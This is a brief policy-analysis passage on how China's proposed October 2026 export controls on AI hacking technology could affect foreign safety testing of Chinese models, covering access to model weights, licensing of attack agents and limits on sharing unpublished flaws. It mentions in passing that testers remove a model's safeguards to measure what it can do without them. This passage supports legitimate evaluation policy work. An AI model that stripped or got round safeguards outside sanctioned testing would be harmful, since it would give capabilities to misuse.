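The export controls on AI hacking technology that China proposed in October 2026 should have little effect on foreign testing of current Chinese models, because testers already have the weights.

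Foreign access to the weights of future models is less certain. If officials treated a general model with strong hacking skills as technology that generates malware, its developer might have to keep the weights in China. Foreign governments could then test the model only through a public service, if there was one, and could not remove its safeguards to see what it can do without them. The restriction would also have a safety benefit, because it would keep the weights from foreign criminals.

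Joint cyber tests would face more direct obstacles. A Chinese laboratory might need a licence to send an attack agent to a foreign partner, and the 2021 vulnerability rule already limits what the laboratory can tell that partner about unpublished flaws. A biology refusal test contains neither malware nor software flaws, so neither set of rules should restrict it.
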